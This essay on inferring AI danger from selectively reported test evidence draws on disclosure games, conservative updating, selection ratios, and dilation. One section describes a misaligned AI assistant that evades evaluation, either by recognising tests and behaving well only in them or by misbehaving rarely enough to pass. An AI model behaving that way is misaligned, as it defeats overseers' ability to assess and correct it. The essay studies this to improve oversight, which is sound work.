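Suppose a system passed one of five runs, and both the developer and a critic who opposes approval have the full log. The developer shows the pass and the critic shows the four failures. The regulator puts the probability of danger above 99.9% without having to work out either side's strategy. Proposals for AI debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, rest on a similar hope that each side will reveal what the other leaves out. But the regulator can infer very little from the silence of a critic who has no access to the log, and outside critics of AI developers usually have none.

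### When the developer may have no evidence

Milgrom suggested studying a salesman whose amount of data is random and impossible to verify, but did not do so. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) analysed such a case, in which investors do not know whether a company's manager has any information. A manager with no information cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can pretend to have none.

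If the regulator is sure that the developer has a result in the earlier example of a pass/fail test run once, silence means a failure and the probability of danger is 64%. If there is only a 90% chance that the developer ran the test, a silent developer may not have run it, and the probability of danger after silence is 39%. That probability is 16% if the chance is 50%, and about 11% if the chance is 10%.

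Any doubt about whether a result exists stops the unravelling. Even with a 99% chance that one exists, the regulator's posterior after silence is 60%, so a developer whose system failed still prefers silence to admitting the failure. In each of these cases, the regulator can calculate a single correct posterior only if it knows how likely the developer was to have run the test. Requiring developers to register tests before running them would help more than another test result, since a developer could no longer hide a failure by letting the regulator think it might not have run the test.

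### Samples that the developer chose

Selection can make evidence more informative. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares random observations with the same number picked as the highest from a larger batch, when the evaluator knows the size of the batch. Suppose a safety score equals a system's true quality plus a normally distributed random error, and the developer submits the best of five scores. On average, the best score is too high by about 1.16 standard deviations of the error, which an evaluator who knows there were five scores can subtract. The remaining error has a standard deviation about a third smaller than the error in a single random score, so the evaluator is better off with the developer's pick.

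The result reverses if the errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail. The highest draws then spread out instead of crowding together as they do with normal errors, so the best of five varies about 21% more than a single score. Di Tillio and colleagues identify a distribution between these cases, the Gumbel, for which selection shifts the score without changing how informative it is.

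They also show that an evaluator can gain by refusing to look at more than a fixed number of results. If the developer chooses the best result from a large batch, and the errors are of a suitable kind, that one result can reveal almost everything, and the developer does the work of producing the batch. Some examiners already work this way. In France, candidates for teaching posts draw two subjects and choose the one they prefer.

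All this requires the evaluator to allow for the size of the batch. An earlier version of the paper (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) found that uncertainty about the size tends to hurt the evaluator, though a selected sample can still be better than a random one. The companies that tested private variants on Chatbot Arena did not tell readers how many they had tested, and the variants probably differed in quality as well, so the favourable result doesn't apply to that leaderboard.

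The theorems don't cover pass/fail tests, but we can count the errors in the running example. Among 1,000 systems, a regulator that approves every system that passes a single run will approve 20 dangerous ones and reject 45 safe ones. If it approves after a best-of-five pass, it will approve 67 dangerous systems and reject almost no safe ones. The selected result is the better guide only for a regulator that thinks rejecting a safe system is worse than approving a dangerous one, a view few people would want a regulator of dangerous AI to hold.

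### How people treat missing evidence

Readers of evidence often fail to make these corrections. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory test of unravelling. One player, the sender, saw a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and chose whether to show it to another player, the receiver. The sender could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess. Under full unravelling, senders would reveal every number from 2 upwards, and receivers would guess 1 whenever they saw nothing.

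Senders revealed high numbers and withheld many low ones. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough when a number was withheld, and they guessed too high on average. Senders' stated beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average, so withholding a low number was often a sensible choice.

The players in that game had to work out the sender's strategy. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Benjamin Enke (2020) instead told participants the selection rule. They had to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them only the numbers among the other five that were on the same side of 100 as their guess.

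Say a participant starts with 130, guesses "above", and then sees 110 and 150. The three visible numbers average 130. The three missing ones must each be 50, 70 or 90, so their expected average is 70, and the best estimate for all six is 100. A substantial share of participants averaged only the numbers they could see. Many of them apparently didn't think of the missing numbers, and the error became less common when Enke made the problem simpler to compute.

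Both experiments used small abstract games, and a regulator has more time and more at stake than a student guessing numbers. But Enke's participants made the mistake even though they could see the rule. An overseer who wants one probability from selected evidence should write down the calculation, including a line for the missing evidence, rather than rely on a general intention to be sceptical.

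### Treating an AI evaluation as a game

The AI system itself may select the evidence, if it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, propose modelling evaluations as games between an evaluator and a system that may be pursuing its own aims. This approach applies even if the system has no real desires, as long as it behaves as if it were reasoning strategically. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this when their software detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode.

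In their illustration, a company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant and releases it only if every test is clean. Before testing, the probability that the assistant is misaligned, meaning it would prefer to write insecure code once in use, is 50%. If a misaligned assistant misbehaved at random on 1% of tasks, 1,000 clean tests would bring that probability below 1 in 20,000. If a misaligned assistant could always tell tests from real use, it would behave well in every test, and the probability would stay at 50%.

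Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that cannot tell tests from real use and gains nothing from behaving well in real use. Its best strategy is to misbehave about once in 1,000 tasks, which gives it a 37% chance of passing every test. By Bayes' rule, the probability of misalignment after 1,000 clean tests is then 27%. The test log is identical in all three cases, and the posterior depends almost entirely on what the evaluator assumes about the system.

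They present these as toy models and warn against trusting a result about a model that doesn't match reality. For instance, longer testing limits the harm in the 27% case, but it may not if the system sometimes knows it is in real use or can do harm the evaluator doesn't notice. I think the models are more useful for exposing an assumption in a safety argument than for supplying the probability to report.

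### What the overseer has to assume

To get a single probability from a game-theoretic model, the overseer has to know what whoever chose the evidence wants. Developers seeking approval want their systems to look safe, but they may also want them to look powerful to investors, and a result that serves one aim can harm the other. A system under test could have a reason to hide its abilities. If the overseer misjudges the direction of the incentive, its correction will move the probability the wrong way.

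The overseer must also know what evidence the other side could have had. In Dye's case this was the chance that a result existed, and in the best-of-five calculation it was the number of runs. The overseer can sometimes get these figures from a developer's logs or budget, but often the developer has withheld them.

Even when both of these are known, a game can have several equilibria. Suppose that in the example with grades from A to E, publishing a result also reveals technical details to competitors, which was Anthropic's stated reason for redacting METR's assessment. Suppose also that this is as bad for a developer as a rise of ten percentage points in the regulator's probability of danger. If no developer publishes, the regulator gives every system a 10% probability of danger. Even a developer with an A could lower this only to 1% by publishing, and a gain of nine points is too small,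 so nobody publishes. If every developer except those with an E publishes, the regulator gives systems with unpublished results a 28% probability. A developer with a D gets 12% by publishing, a gain of 16 points, so it keeps publishing, as do developers with better grades.

Three more equilibria lie between these, in which silence implies about 12%, 15% or 20%. In each equilibrium, all the parties reason correctly and agree about the costs and the grades. The regulator can average over the five if past behaviour shows how likely each one is. Otherwise it could report the full range of 10% to 28%, in the spirit of the conservative updating that de Cooman and Zaffalon (2003) propose in *Updating with incomplete observations*.

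## Computing a range when the selection rule is unknown

Conservative updating suits a regulator that has a good model of its tests but no model of the developer. De Cooman and Zaffalon point out that modelling how information goes missing can be as hard as modelling the subject itself. One hospital's model of lung disease will probably work at another hospital, but its model of which questions doctors forget to ask probably won't. AI developers may differ just as much in what they leave out.

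### Conservative updating

The regulator considers every selection rule consistent with what it knows. It discards any rule that could not have produced the evidence, applies Bayes' rule under each of the rest, and reports the lowest and highest posteriors.

There are infinitely many such rules, but de Cooman and Zaffalon prove that when the evidence is a set of results with gaps, the regulator only has to consider each possible way of filling the gaps. In the earlier two-test example, suppose the developer reports a pass on test 1 and says nothing about test 2. The probability of danger is 27% if the system failed test 2 and 0.5% if it passed. Every selection rule gives a weighted average of these two figures, so the range is 0.5% to 27%, which includes the 2.3% that follows from coarsening at random.

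This shortcut assumes that the developer's choice of what to report depends only on the test results. If the developer has other reasons to think the system dangerous, and those reasons affect what it reports, the true posterior could lie outside the range.

In a medical example from the same paper, a smoker has an abnormal X-ray, and nobody has recorded whether the patient has tuberculosis, bronchitis or shortness of breath. Standard updating ignores these gaps and gives lung cancer a probability of about 65%, so the doctor diagnoses cancer. Conservative updating considers every combination of the missing facts and gives a range of 10% to 94%, so the doctor has to find out more. The low end applies if the patient has tuberculosis, which would explain the X-ray. The high end applies if the patient is short of breath but has neither tuberculosis nor bronchitis. Someone who knows why the information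 is missing can narrow this range, but using that knowledge correctly will never give a probability outside it.

Sometimes the range is 0 to 1, which is uninformative. This can happen when developers can withhold passes as well as failures, because the regulator may be unable to rule out that only developers of dangerous systems send passes, or that only developers of safe ones do. The range for the contestant's chosen door in the three-door puzzle is also 0 to 1 if the host may decline to open a door.

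### Gaps with different causes

Full conservative updating treats every gap in the evidence as a possible result of selection, even a gap that arose at random. Zaffalon and Miranda (2014), in *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness*, therefore distinguish between gaps that arose at random and gaps with an unknown cause. They ignore the random gaps, as standard updating does, and consider every possible way of filling the others.

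Suppose a system passed the first of three tests and the other two results are missing. A power cut wiped the records of test 2, which would have happened whatever the result, but nobody has explained why the result of test 3 is missing. The regulator ignores test 2, calculates the probability with test 3 as a pass and then as a fail, and gets a range of 0.5% to 27%. If it did not believe the power cut explanation, it would have to try every combination of results for tests 2 and 3, and the range would be 0.1% to 86%.

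Zaffalon and Miranda give the example of a patient who arrives short of breath. A junior doctor finds no sign of bronchitis, orders no tests, and learns only that the patient either smokes or has recently been to Asia, but not both. A senior doctor treats the missing tests as random, because the junior doctor ordered none, but suspects that the patient had a reason to be vague. The probability of cancer is 42.3% for a smoker who hasn't travelled and 5.2% for a traveller who doesn't smoke, so the range is 5.2% to 42.3%. Treating the vagueness as random gives 41.8%, almost the top of the range, because the model contains far more smokers than recent visitors to Asia. The patient turns out to be a traveller, an X-ray is abnormal, and the doctor correctly diagnoses tuberculosis. A doctor who had ordered the X-ray without asking about travel would have put the probability of cancer at 86%.

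Even when a gap is correctly judged to be random, the range may not contain the answer that complete data would give. In another of their examples, they use six patient records to estimate how often visitors to Asia have tuberculosis. Treating missing tuberculosis results as random and missing travel histories as unexplained gives a range of 50% to 87%. The complete records would have given 37.5%. The range misses it because the method ignores one missing tuberculosis result, which happened to be negative.

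### The selection ratio

In the running example, the regulator doesn't know how many results are missing, and the developer may behave differently because it suspects its system is dangerous. Bounding the effect of selection is then easier than listing everything that might be missing.

If all developers retry until they pass, the chance of seeing a pass rises fivefold for dangerous systems but only by a factor of 1.05 for safe ones. Dividing 5 by 1.05 gives the selection ratio, 4.75. Multiplying the honest likelihood ratio by it gives the likelihood ratio for what the regulator really saw, so Bayes' rule becomes:

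posterior odds = prior odds × honest likelihood ratio × selection ratio

Suppose that either type of developer may run the test once or retry until it passes, and the regulator doesn't know which. The selection ratio ranges from 0.95, if only developers of safe systems retry, to 5, if only developers of dangerous systems do. Multiplying the honest odds of danger after a pass, 0.0234, by these ratios gives a probability of danger between 2.2% and 10.5%. Any mixture of these behaviours gives a result inside that range.

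Often the regulator cannot describe the developer's options this well. It may be willing to say only that selection changed the odds by at most a factor of K in either direction:

| K | Selection ratio | Probability of danger after a pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 1.2% to 4.5% |
| 5 | 0.2 to 5 | 0.5% to 10.5% |
| 10 | 0.1 to 10 | 0.2% to 19.0% |

A passed test can leave the probability of danger above the prior of 10%. An honestly reported pass divides the odds of danger by 4.75, so a selection ratio of 4.75 cancels its effect, and with a higher ratio the pass raises the probability of danger. The ratio would be 10 if developers of dangerous systems retried until they passed, while developers of safe ones ran the test once and sent in only half of their passes because they had better evidence to offer. In that case, 19% of the submitted passes would come from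 dangerous systems.

The low end of the range also needs a plausible explanation. A ratio of 0.1 would require developers of dangerous systems to withhold nine out of ten of their passes while developers of safe systems reported all of theirs, and it's hard to see why they would. A regulator that suspects only flattering selection should use a lopsided range for the ratio, such as 0.95 to 10, which gives a probability of danger between 2.2% and 19.0%.

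The regulator can also avoid choosing K by reporting the selection ratio at which its decision would change, which is 2.25 for a threshold of 5%. Readers can then accept the approval if they think the developer could not have more than doubled the odds, but not if they think it could have tripled them.

### Worst-case bounds for missing data

Economists and medical statisticians have worked on similar problems for decades. Horowitz and Manski (1995) studied surveys in which some people do not answer. Except in special cases, nobody can then calculate a figure for the whole population without making assumptions about the missing answers that the data cannot test. But it is still possible to calculate bounds. The earlier range of 47.5% to 97.5%, for a developer that may have withheld half of its runs, was a bound of this kind. The lecture slides *Partial Identification* give the general formula,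 which for a safety test is:

lowest pass rate = share of runs reported × pass rate among reported runs

highest pass rate = lowest pass rate + share of runs missing

If a developer ran a test 100 times and reported 90 runs, of which 87 were passes, the overall pass rate is between 87% and 97%. The width of this range always equals the share of runs that are missing.

This method also considers every possible result for the missing runs, but it doesn't use a prior. It gives a range for the pass rate, and the regulator still needs a prior and the test's error rates to turn that range into a probability of danger. The regulator also has to know how many runs are missing.

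The statistician William Cochran considered bounds of this kind for surveys in the 1950s but gave them up because they were often too wide to be useful. Defenders of these bounds reply that people who disagree about the missing data can all accept them. This would help when a developer and its critics disagree about what the developer left out, although both may still find the range too wide to be useful.

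### Sensitivity analysis for publication bias

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, and it can mislead if journals prefer to publish striking results. In 2020 Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele proposed a method that is less pessimistic than worst-case bounds. They suppose that studies with statistically significant results in the expected direction are more likely to be published than the rest by some factor. To correct for this, they multiply the weight of each of the other published studies by that factor. An analyst can raise the factor until the pooled effect disappears and report how strong the bias would have to be to explain the result, though sometimes no factor is large enough.

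An overseer could treat test runs in the same way. Suppose a developer submits 95 passes and 5 failures. If the developer was twice as likely to submit a pass as a failure, the 5 failures represent 10, and the corrected pass rate is about 90%. If the developer was ten times as likely to submit a pass, the 5 failures represent 50, and the corrected rate is about 66%.

This multiplier compares good results with bad ones, whereas the selection ratio compares dangerous systems with safe ones. When a developer submits no failures, as with the single pass in the running example, multiplying the failures by ten still gives zero, so the corrected pass rate stays at 100% however strong the bias. A calculation with the selection ratio still gives an answer because it also uses the prior and the test's known error rates.

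Other methods for meta-analysis use the share of studies that were never published. *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models* (2025) cautiously bounds the bias over many possible selection rules. *A likelihood-based sensitivity analysis for addressing publication bias in meta-analysis* (2024) assumes a particular form for the rule. In its simulations, about 70% of studies were published, and assuming a slightly wrong form could make the bias slightly larger. A developer's computing records might similarly show the share of test runs that went unreported, but the developer's selection can depart from the assumed form much further than the selection in these simulations did.

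### Belief inertia

If a credal set includes both certainty of danger and certainty of safety, its range stays at 0 to 1 whatever the tests show. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Vallinder proves in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that leaving out extreme opinions is not enough to prevent it.

Suppose a coin of unknown bias lands heads 500 times in a thousand tosses. If the credal set includes every prior over the bias, each member moves towards one half, but some move so little that the range for the next toss is as wide as before. The philosopher James Joyce mentioned, but did not endorse, a possible remedy, which is to require every prior to start with a probability of heads inside some narrower range, say 10% to 90%, and to give some probability to every interval of possible biases. But a prior can meet both conditions and still change very little with new evidence.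 For example, a prior equivalent to having seen 6,000 earlier tosses with 85% heads will give the next toss an 80% probability of heads after the thousand new ones. Similar priors exist for every other value between 10% and 90%, so the range never becomes narrower than that.

Limiting how much weight a prior can have relative to the data solves the problem. In Walley's marble model, which Zaffalon and Miranda apply to incomplete data, every prior has the weight of the same fixed number of observations. If that number is one, the thousand tosses leave a range of 49.95% to 50.05%. Vallinder suggests limiting how far each prior can favour heads over tails, but this isn't enough on its own, because a prior within that limit can still have arbitrarily large weight.

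Vallinder also objects to such limits on philosophical grounds. Joyce and others adopt credal sets because they think a precise probability goes beyond the evidence, but a limit on stubbornness also goes beyond it. Vallinder argues that without a limit, they would have to give a vacuous range to almost every claim that their evidence does not strictly prove or disprove. I think an overseer should accept the limit and state it, because without one a regulator could not learn from tests.

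Selected evidence can cause a similar problem even if the prior is exactly 10%. Suppose the developer submits several passes, and each has its own selection ratio between 1/K and K. If K is 2, the upper end of the range falls to 0.8% after three passes. If K is 5, each pass raises the upper end slightly, to 16% after ten, while the lower end falls almost to zero. At a K of 4.75, selection can cancel the evidence from an honest pass. Above that value, more passes of the same kind only widen the range, so the regulator should ask for better documentation of the passes it already has.

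### Bayesian brittleness

Errors in the model of the test can matter as much as the prior. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) studied measurements on a continuous scale, such as a score with many decimal places. They proved that if the measurements are precise enough, an arbitrarily small change to the model, one that barely alters the probability of any event, can move the posterior estimate almost anywhere in its possible range. Collecting more data does not prevent this.

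In one example, the goal is to estimate the average of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1, and the only measurement is very close to 0.5. A reasonable model gives an estimate of 0.5. A second model is identical except in a very narrow gap around 0.5, where a measurement is almost impossible unless the true average is close to 1. The two models agree almost perfectly before the measurement. But because the measurement fell in the gap, the second model puts the average close to 1. A third model, with the same gap but 0 in place of 1, puts it close to 0.

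We could forbid models that make the observed data so improbable. Owhadi and colleagues show the drawback with another example, in which the estimate can be at most 50% before any data arrive. If every distribution in the model must give the data exactly the same probability, the limit stays at 50%, but nothing can be learned from the data. If the probability of the data may be up to twice or half a reference value, the upper limit after the data is 80%, and with a factor of ten it is 99%. As with the selection ratio, a factor of two in each direction can multiply the odds by four, which turns even odds into 80%. If the tolerance applies to each data point separately, it compounds, so a tolerance of 10% per point gives an upper limit of 87% after ten points and over 99.9% after fifty.

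*Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013), which contains the full proofs, argues that Bayesian sensitivity analysis always looks for the worst prior after seeing the data, so objecting that nobody would believe in a model with a gap exactly where the measurement fell would dismiss the whole practice. That seems right about method, but a regulator that can give a reason for excluding a model may still do so.

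A better reply for the running example is that the results do not apply when there are only a few possible outcomes. Owhadi and colleagues illustrate this with a bag of 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the rest are fair. If a coin picked at random lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the unfair one is about 91%, and small errors in the number of coins or their fairness hardly change that. Likewise, in a pass/fail test, if dangerous systems pass 21% of the time instead of 20%, the probability of danger after an honest pass rises from 2.3% to 2.4%.

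They suggest using coarser models where information is limited. An overseer who calculates a probability from the exact wording of a long transcript is close to the brittle case, because two models of how dangerous systems write can agree about almost everything and still give that transcript vastly different probabilities. If the overseer first sorts transcripts into a few categories, the calculation loses detail but depends less on small errors in the model.

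### Dropping implausible priors

Another response to inertia is to let the evidence remove members of the credal set, so that even a vacuous range can narrow. The Alpha Cut rule discards any member that assigned the evidence a probability below some fraction, alpha, of the highest probability any member assigned it. It then updates the rest by Bayes' rule.

Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, tested the rule with alpha at 0.75 and found several faults. The rule can overreact to very little evidence. For example, it discards the hypothesis that a coin is fair after one toss lands heads. It can also stop learning. A range that starts out vacuous narrows to between 75% and 100% after one head, and stays there after 199 more heads in a row.

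The rule can guarantee a loss because it makes separate cuts for a bet on heads and a bet on tails. After three heads and one tail, the lower probabilities are 74% for heads and 72% for tails, which add up to more than 100%. A simulated player using them would buy a ticket that pays a dollar on heads for 60 cents and one that pays a dollar on tails for another 60 cents, losing 20 cents either way. In repeated betting, Alpha Cut did no better than keeping every prior, and a Bayesian with one flat prior did at least as well as both.

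Alpha Cut has a further problem with selected evidence. In the running example, the regulator sees a pass 87.5% of the time if all developers run the test once, 92% if only developers of safe systems retry, 95.5% if only developers of dangerous ones do, and 100% if everyone retries. Suppose these four possibilities make up the set. With alpha at 0.9, Alpha Cut discards only honest reporting, because developers who retry produce passes more reliably. With alpha at 0.95, only the two possibilities in which developers of dangerous systems retry survive, and the range is 10% to 10.5%. The regulator would then be almost certain from one pass that the developer is dishonest.

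Peden and colleagues prefer an approach called Calibration, which bases ranges on information about actual frequencies. The useful frequency for an overseer is how often developers select their results, but a single submitted pass provides very little evidence about that.

### Measures that narrow the range

A regulator can narrow the range by making some selection rules impossible or by finding out how often developers use them. The table shows how different measures would affect the range in the running example, assuming developers either stop after one run or retry until they pass.

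| What the regulator knows | Selection ratio | Probability of danger after a pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about retries | 0.95 to 5 | 2.2% to 10.5% |
| Developers could retry at most twice | 0.95 to 2.4 | 2.2% to 5.4% |
| Developers could retry at most once | 0.95 to 1.8 | 2.2% to 4.0% |
| The developer registered one run and had to report it | 1 | 2.3% |
| Auditors check half of all submissions | at most 3 | at most 6.6% |
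| 107 random audits found no retries | at most 2.25 | at most 5% |

Preregistration requires the developer to name its tests and the number of runs in advance and to report every result. With one registered run there is nothing to select, so the ratio is 1. A regulator with a 5% threshold could allow one retry but not two. Registration helps less if the developer can try many tests in private and then register one it knows the system will pass. If developers of dangerous systems can always find such a test, the ratio can again be as high as 5.

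A run log that includes every result also brings the ratio to 1, because the regulator can use all of them. If the log shows that a second run took place but not how it ended, the ratio is uncertain. A failure would multiply the odds of danger by 16 and a pass would multiply them by 0.21, so the ratio can be anywhere between 0.21 and 16, and the probability of danger anywhere from 0.5% to 27%. This range is much wider than if the regulator had not known about the second run and had assumed at most one retry. The developer can resolve the uncertainty about the second run by handing over its result, and a refusal would be a reason to suspect a failure.

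Random audits can catch selected submissions. Suppose auditors check a random half of all submissions and reject any of those that needed a retry. On the first run, 20% of dangerous systems pass. If the developers of the other 80% all retry until they pass, half of those systems get through unaudited. The regulator sees a pass for 60% of dangerous systems, three times the honest rate, so the selection ratio is 3. To lower the ratio to 2.25, auditing alone would have to cover 69% of submissions.

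Audits can also show how common retries are, but this takes many audits because most passes come from safe systems. The regulator's threshold corresponds to 31% of developers of dangerous systems being willing to retry. At that level, only 25 of every 900 passes would have needed a retry, so a small number of audits could easily miss them all. It would take 107 audits that found no retries to exclude that level with 95% confidence. Thirty such audits would not even exclude, with the same confidence, the possibility that every developer of a dangerous system retries.

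A regulator that relies on past audits also assumes that developers will keep behaving as they did. Zaffalon and Miranda doubt such assumptions in general, because people who withhold information often do so intelligently and for a purpose. A developer with a clean record may start rerunning tests when a more valuable system fails one.

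## Dilation, or how new evidence can widen the range

Most people expect evidence to narrow a range. Sometimes, though, an overseer can know in advance that a piece of evidence will widen it, whatever the evidence turns out to be. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman made the first systematic study of this effect, dilation, in 1993. In the strict sense, an experiment dilates a claim if every observation it could produce satisfies

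lower posterior < lower prior ≤ upper prior < upper posterior

The new range must extend beyond the old one at both ends. If the claim starts with a single probability, such as the 10% for danger in the running example, the new range must extend both below and above it.

### Coins that dilate

In an example of Walley's, someone tosses a fair coin twice and may make the second toss depend on the first. An observer knows that each toss has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, but not whether or how the second depends on the first. Both tosses land heads half the time if the second always copies the first, and never if it always does the opposite, so the probability of two heads is anywhere from 0 to 1/2. If the observer then sees the second toss land heads, dividing that range by 1/2, the probability of the observation, gives a range of 0 to 1 for heads on the first toss. Seeing tails would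 have given the same range.

In *Demystifying Dilation*, Pedersen and Wheeler build on Seidenfeld and Wasserman's theorems to explain when dilation can happen. The observation must be evidence against the claim under the distributions that give the lowest posterior, and evidence for it under those that give the highest. When the claim starts with a single probability, this condition is also sufficient. Dilation is impossible if the claim and the observation are independent under every distribution in the set.

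Dilation doesn't require complete ignorance, as an example adapted from Pedersen and Wheeler's *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions* shows. Suppose a regulator puts the probability that a system is dangerous between 10% and 90%, and a colleague guesses by tossing a fair coin, with heads for "dangerous" and tails for "safe". Before the toss, the probability that the guess will be right is exactly 1/2. If the coin lands heads, the guess is right only if the system is dangerous, so the range becomes 10% to 90%. If it lands tails, the guess is right only if the system is safe, and the range is again 10% to 90%. Few people would find it troubling that the range widens either way.

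A puzzle published by the philosopher Roger White in 2010 reverses this arrangement. Topey's *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* gives a version in which Jack knows whether some claim is true and Mark has no idea. Jack paints over a fair coin, then writes whichever is true, the claim or its denial, on the heads side and the other on the tails side. He tosses the coin, and Mark sees the claim land face up. Mark now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true.

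If Mark had been 90% sure of the claim, he should now be 90% sure of heads. In general, if a distribution gives the claim a probability of x, it gives heads a probability of x when the claim lands face up and 1 − x when the denial does. Mark's credal set contains a distribution for every x from 0 to 1, so his probability of heads widens from exactly 1/2 to the full range from 0 to 1, whichever side he sees.

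### A certified component

The Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game-show host opens one of three doors, has an oversight version where the probability range dilates because the selection rule is unknown. Exactly one of a system's three components is faulty, and each is equally likely to be the one. The overseer has picked component 1 to inspect. The developer, who knows where the fault is, must then truthfully certify one of the other two as sound.

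Consider 300 such systems, with 100 faults in each component. When component 2 is faulty, the developer has to certify component 3, and when component 3 is faulty it has to certify component 2. It has a choice only when component 1 is faulty. Let q be the share of those cases in which it certifies component 2. Component 2 then receives 100 + 100q certificates, and component 1 is faulty in 100q of those cases. So:

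probability that component 1 is faulty after a certificate for component 2 = q / (1 + q)

probability that component 1 is faulty after a certificate for component 3 = (1 − q) / (2 − q)

| How often the developer certifies component 2 when component 1 is faulty | Component 1 faulty, after a certificate for component 2 | Component 1 faulty, after a certificate for component 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 50% | 0% |
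| Three times in four | 43% | 20% |
| Half the time | 33% | 33% |
| Never | 0% | 50% |

An overseer who knows nothing about this habit goes from 1/3 to a range of 0 to 1/2 whichever component the developer certifies.

The wider range does not worsen the decision about what to inspect. After either certificate, the fault must be in component 1 or in the remaining uncertified component, whose probability of containing the fault ranges from 1/2 to 1. Switching the inspection to that component is therefore better than staying with component 1, unless each has a probability of exactly 1/2, in which case the two choices are equally good. Over all 300 systems, switching finds 200 faults and staying finds 100, whatever the developer's habit.

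This depends on the developer having to issue a certificate every time. If it could decline, it might issue one only when the overseer had already picked the faulty component, and an overseer who switched would then miss the fault.

### Whether the evidence is irrelevant

White first objects that Mark's evidence looks irrelevant to the coin. Mark knows nothing about the claim, so seeing the claim land face up shouldn't change his opinion about heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the observation is irrelevant only if the probability of the claim is exactly 1/2. Someone certain that the claim is true would take the observation as proof of heads, and someone certain that it is false would take it as proof of tails. The evidence may still bear on the coin even though Mark doesn't know how.

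The same answer works for the certificate. The probability that component 1 is faulty stays at 1/3 after either certificate only if the fixed habit is an even split. A Bayesian who keeps to single probabilities can still defend 1/3 by saying that nothing favours component 2 over component 3, so a certificate for either is equally likely when component 1 is faulty. That is reasonable if the numbering is arbitrary, but harder to defend if one component is cheaper to certify or the developer would like to keep inspectors away from it.

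Pedersen and Wheeler agree with White's main opponent, James Joyce, that the coin and the announcement are not independent, but they also construct a consistent credal set in which the probability of heads stays at 1/2 after the announcement, as White says it should. This is possible because, when probabilities are ranges, one event can be irrelevant to a second even though the second is relevant to the first. Seeing which side faces up leaves heads at 1/2, but seeing the coin land heads can widen the range for which side faces up. They call dilation improper when the model leaves out something the person knows about how two events are related, and they think Mark's is improper.

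They support this with a betting game that uses two coins, a fair one and one of unknown bias that stands for the claim. A truthful opponent announces whether the coins match, and when they do, the player bets at even odds on how the fair coin landed. A player who chooses heads or tails by tossing another fair coin breaks even on average, whatever the bias. But if the player always bets on heads and the biased coin lands heads only 20% of the time, the player wins 20% of the bets. An opponent who knows the player's strategy before choosing the bias can exploit any strategy except choosing by a fair coin toss.

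The game shows that a person can act safely without knowing the bias. It gives less support to the belief that heads still has a probability of 1/2, because the protection comes from betting at random. A regulator that treated a developer's evidence as irrelevant and then always made the same decision would not have that protection.

Hart and Titelbaum offer a different explanation of why White's puzzle feels odd, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Mark learns a biconditional, a statement of the form "heads if and only if the claim is true", and people find the effects of learning biconditionals strange even when every probability is precise. This may well be right about the puzzle, but it doesn't explain dilation in general, since the observer of Walley's coins learns only that a toss landed heads, and the overseer learns only which component the developer certified.

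### Whether to adopt a known future belief now

White's stronger objection uses the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Roughly, a person who knows what probability they will rationally give a claim tomorrow should give it that probability today. After the toss, Mark must have the same attitude to heads as to the claim, because he knows that either both are true or both are false. He could move the claim to 1/2 or widen heads to 0 to 1. He would make the same change whichever side landed up, so reflection would require him to have made it before the toss. He would then have started with the claim at 1/2, or with a range of 0 to 1 for a coin he knows to be fair. White concludes that Mark should never have had a range for the claim.

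In the inspection example, reflection would seem to require the overseer to adopt a range of 0 to 1/2 before the developer certifies anything, even though each component has a known 1/3 chance of being faulty.

Joyce replies that the two possible later states differ even though their ranges are the same. The table above shows how they differ. If the developer always certifies component 2 when it can, the probability is 50% after that certificate and 0% after the other. The developer certifies component 2 in two cases out of three, so the average is still 1/3. Every other habit also averages to 1/3. Each distribution in the credal set therefore obeys reflection, and the conflict appears only when someone compares the two ranges and ignores which habit produces which figure.

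The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Bradley and Steele among others, also concludes that the set represents the belief and the range only summarizes it. It adds that some of Mark's opinions were imprecise from the start. Before the toss, his probability that the coin lands heads and the claim is true ranged from 0 to 1/2.

Topey rejects this defence. He argues that the distributions in a set are a mathematical model of a person's state of mind, so a defender has to say what difference in Mark's attitude to heads corresponds to the difference between the sets. The difference in what Mark knows about the claim is not enough, because reflection can apply even when two later states differ in that way.

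To show this, Topey imagines that Mark has forgotten who came to his party. Mark thinks it 30% likely that Amanda came, and 70% likely for each of Becky and Carl. Jill will tell him that Amanda and one of the other two, whom she will name, either both came or both stayed away. According to Topey, Mark will then think it 50% likely that Amanda came, whichever name he hears, so he should give her 50% now.

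The example leaves out how Jill chooses what to say. Both statements could be true, so Mark should update on her choosing to make one of them. If the friends decided independently, and Jill tosses a coin when both statements are true, Amanda's probability is 43% whichever statement Mark hears. It is already 43% once he knows that at least one statement is true. Topey's figure therefore needs correcting, but his point about reflection still holds. Mark's possible later states link Amanda to different friends but give her the same probability, and he should adopt that probability beforehand.

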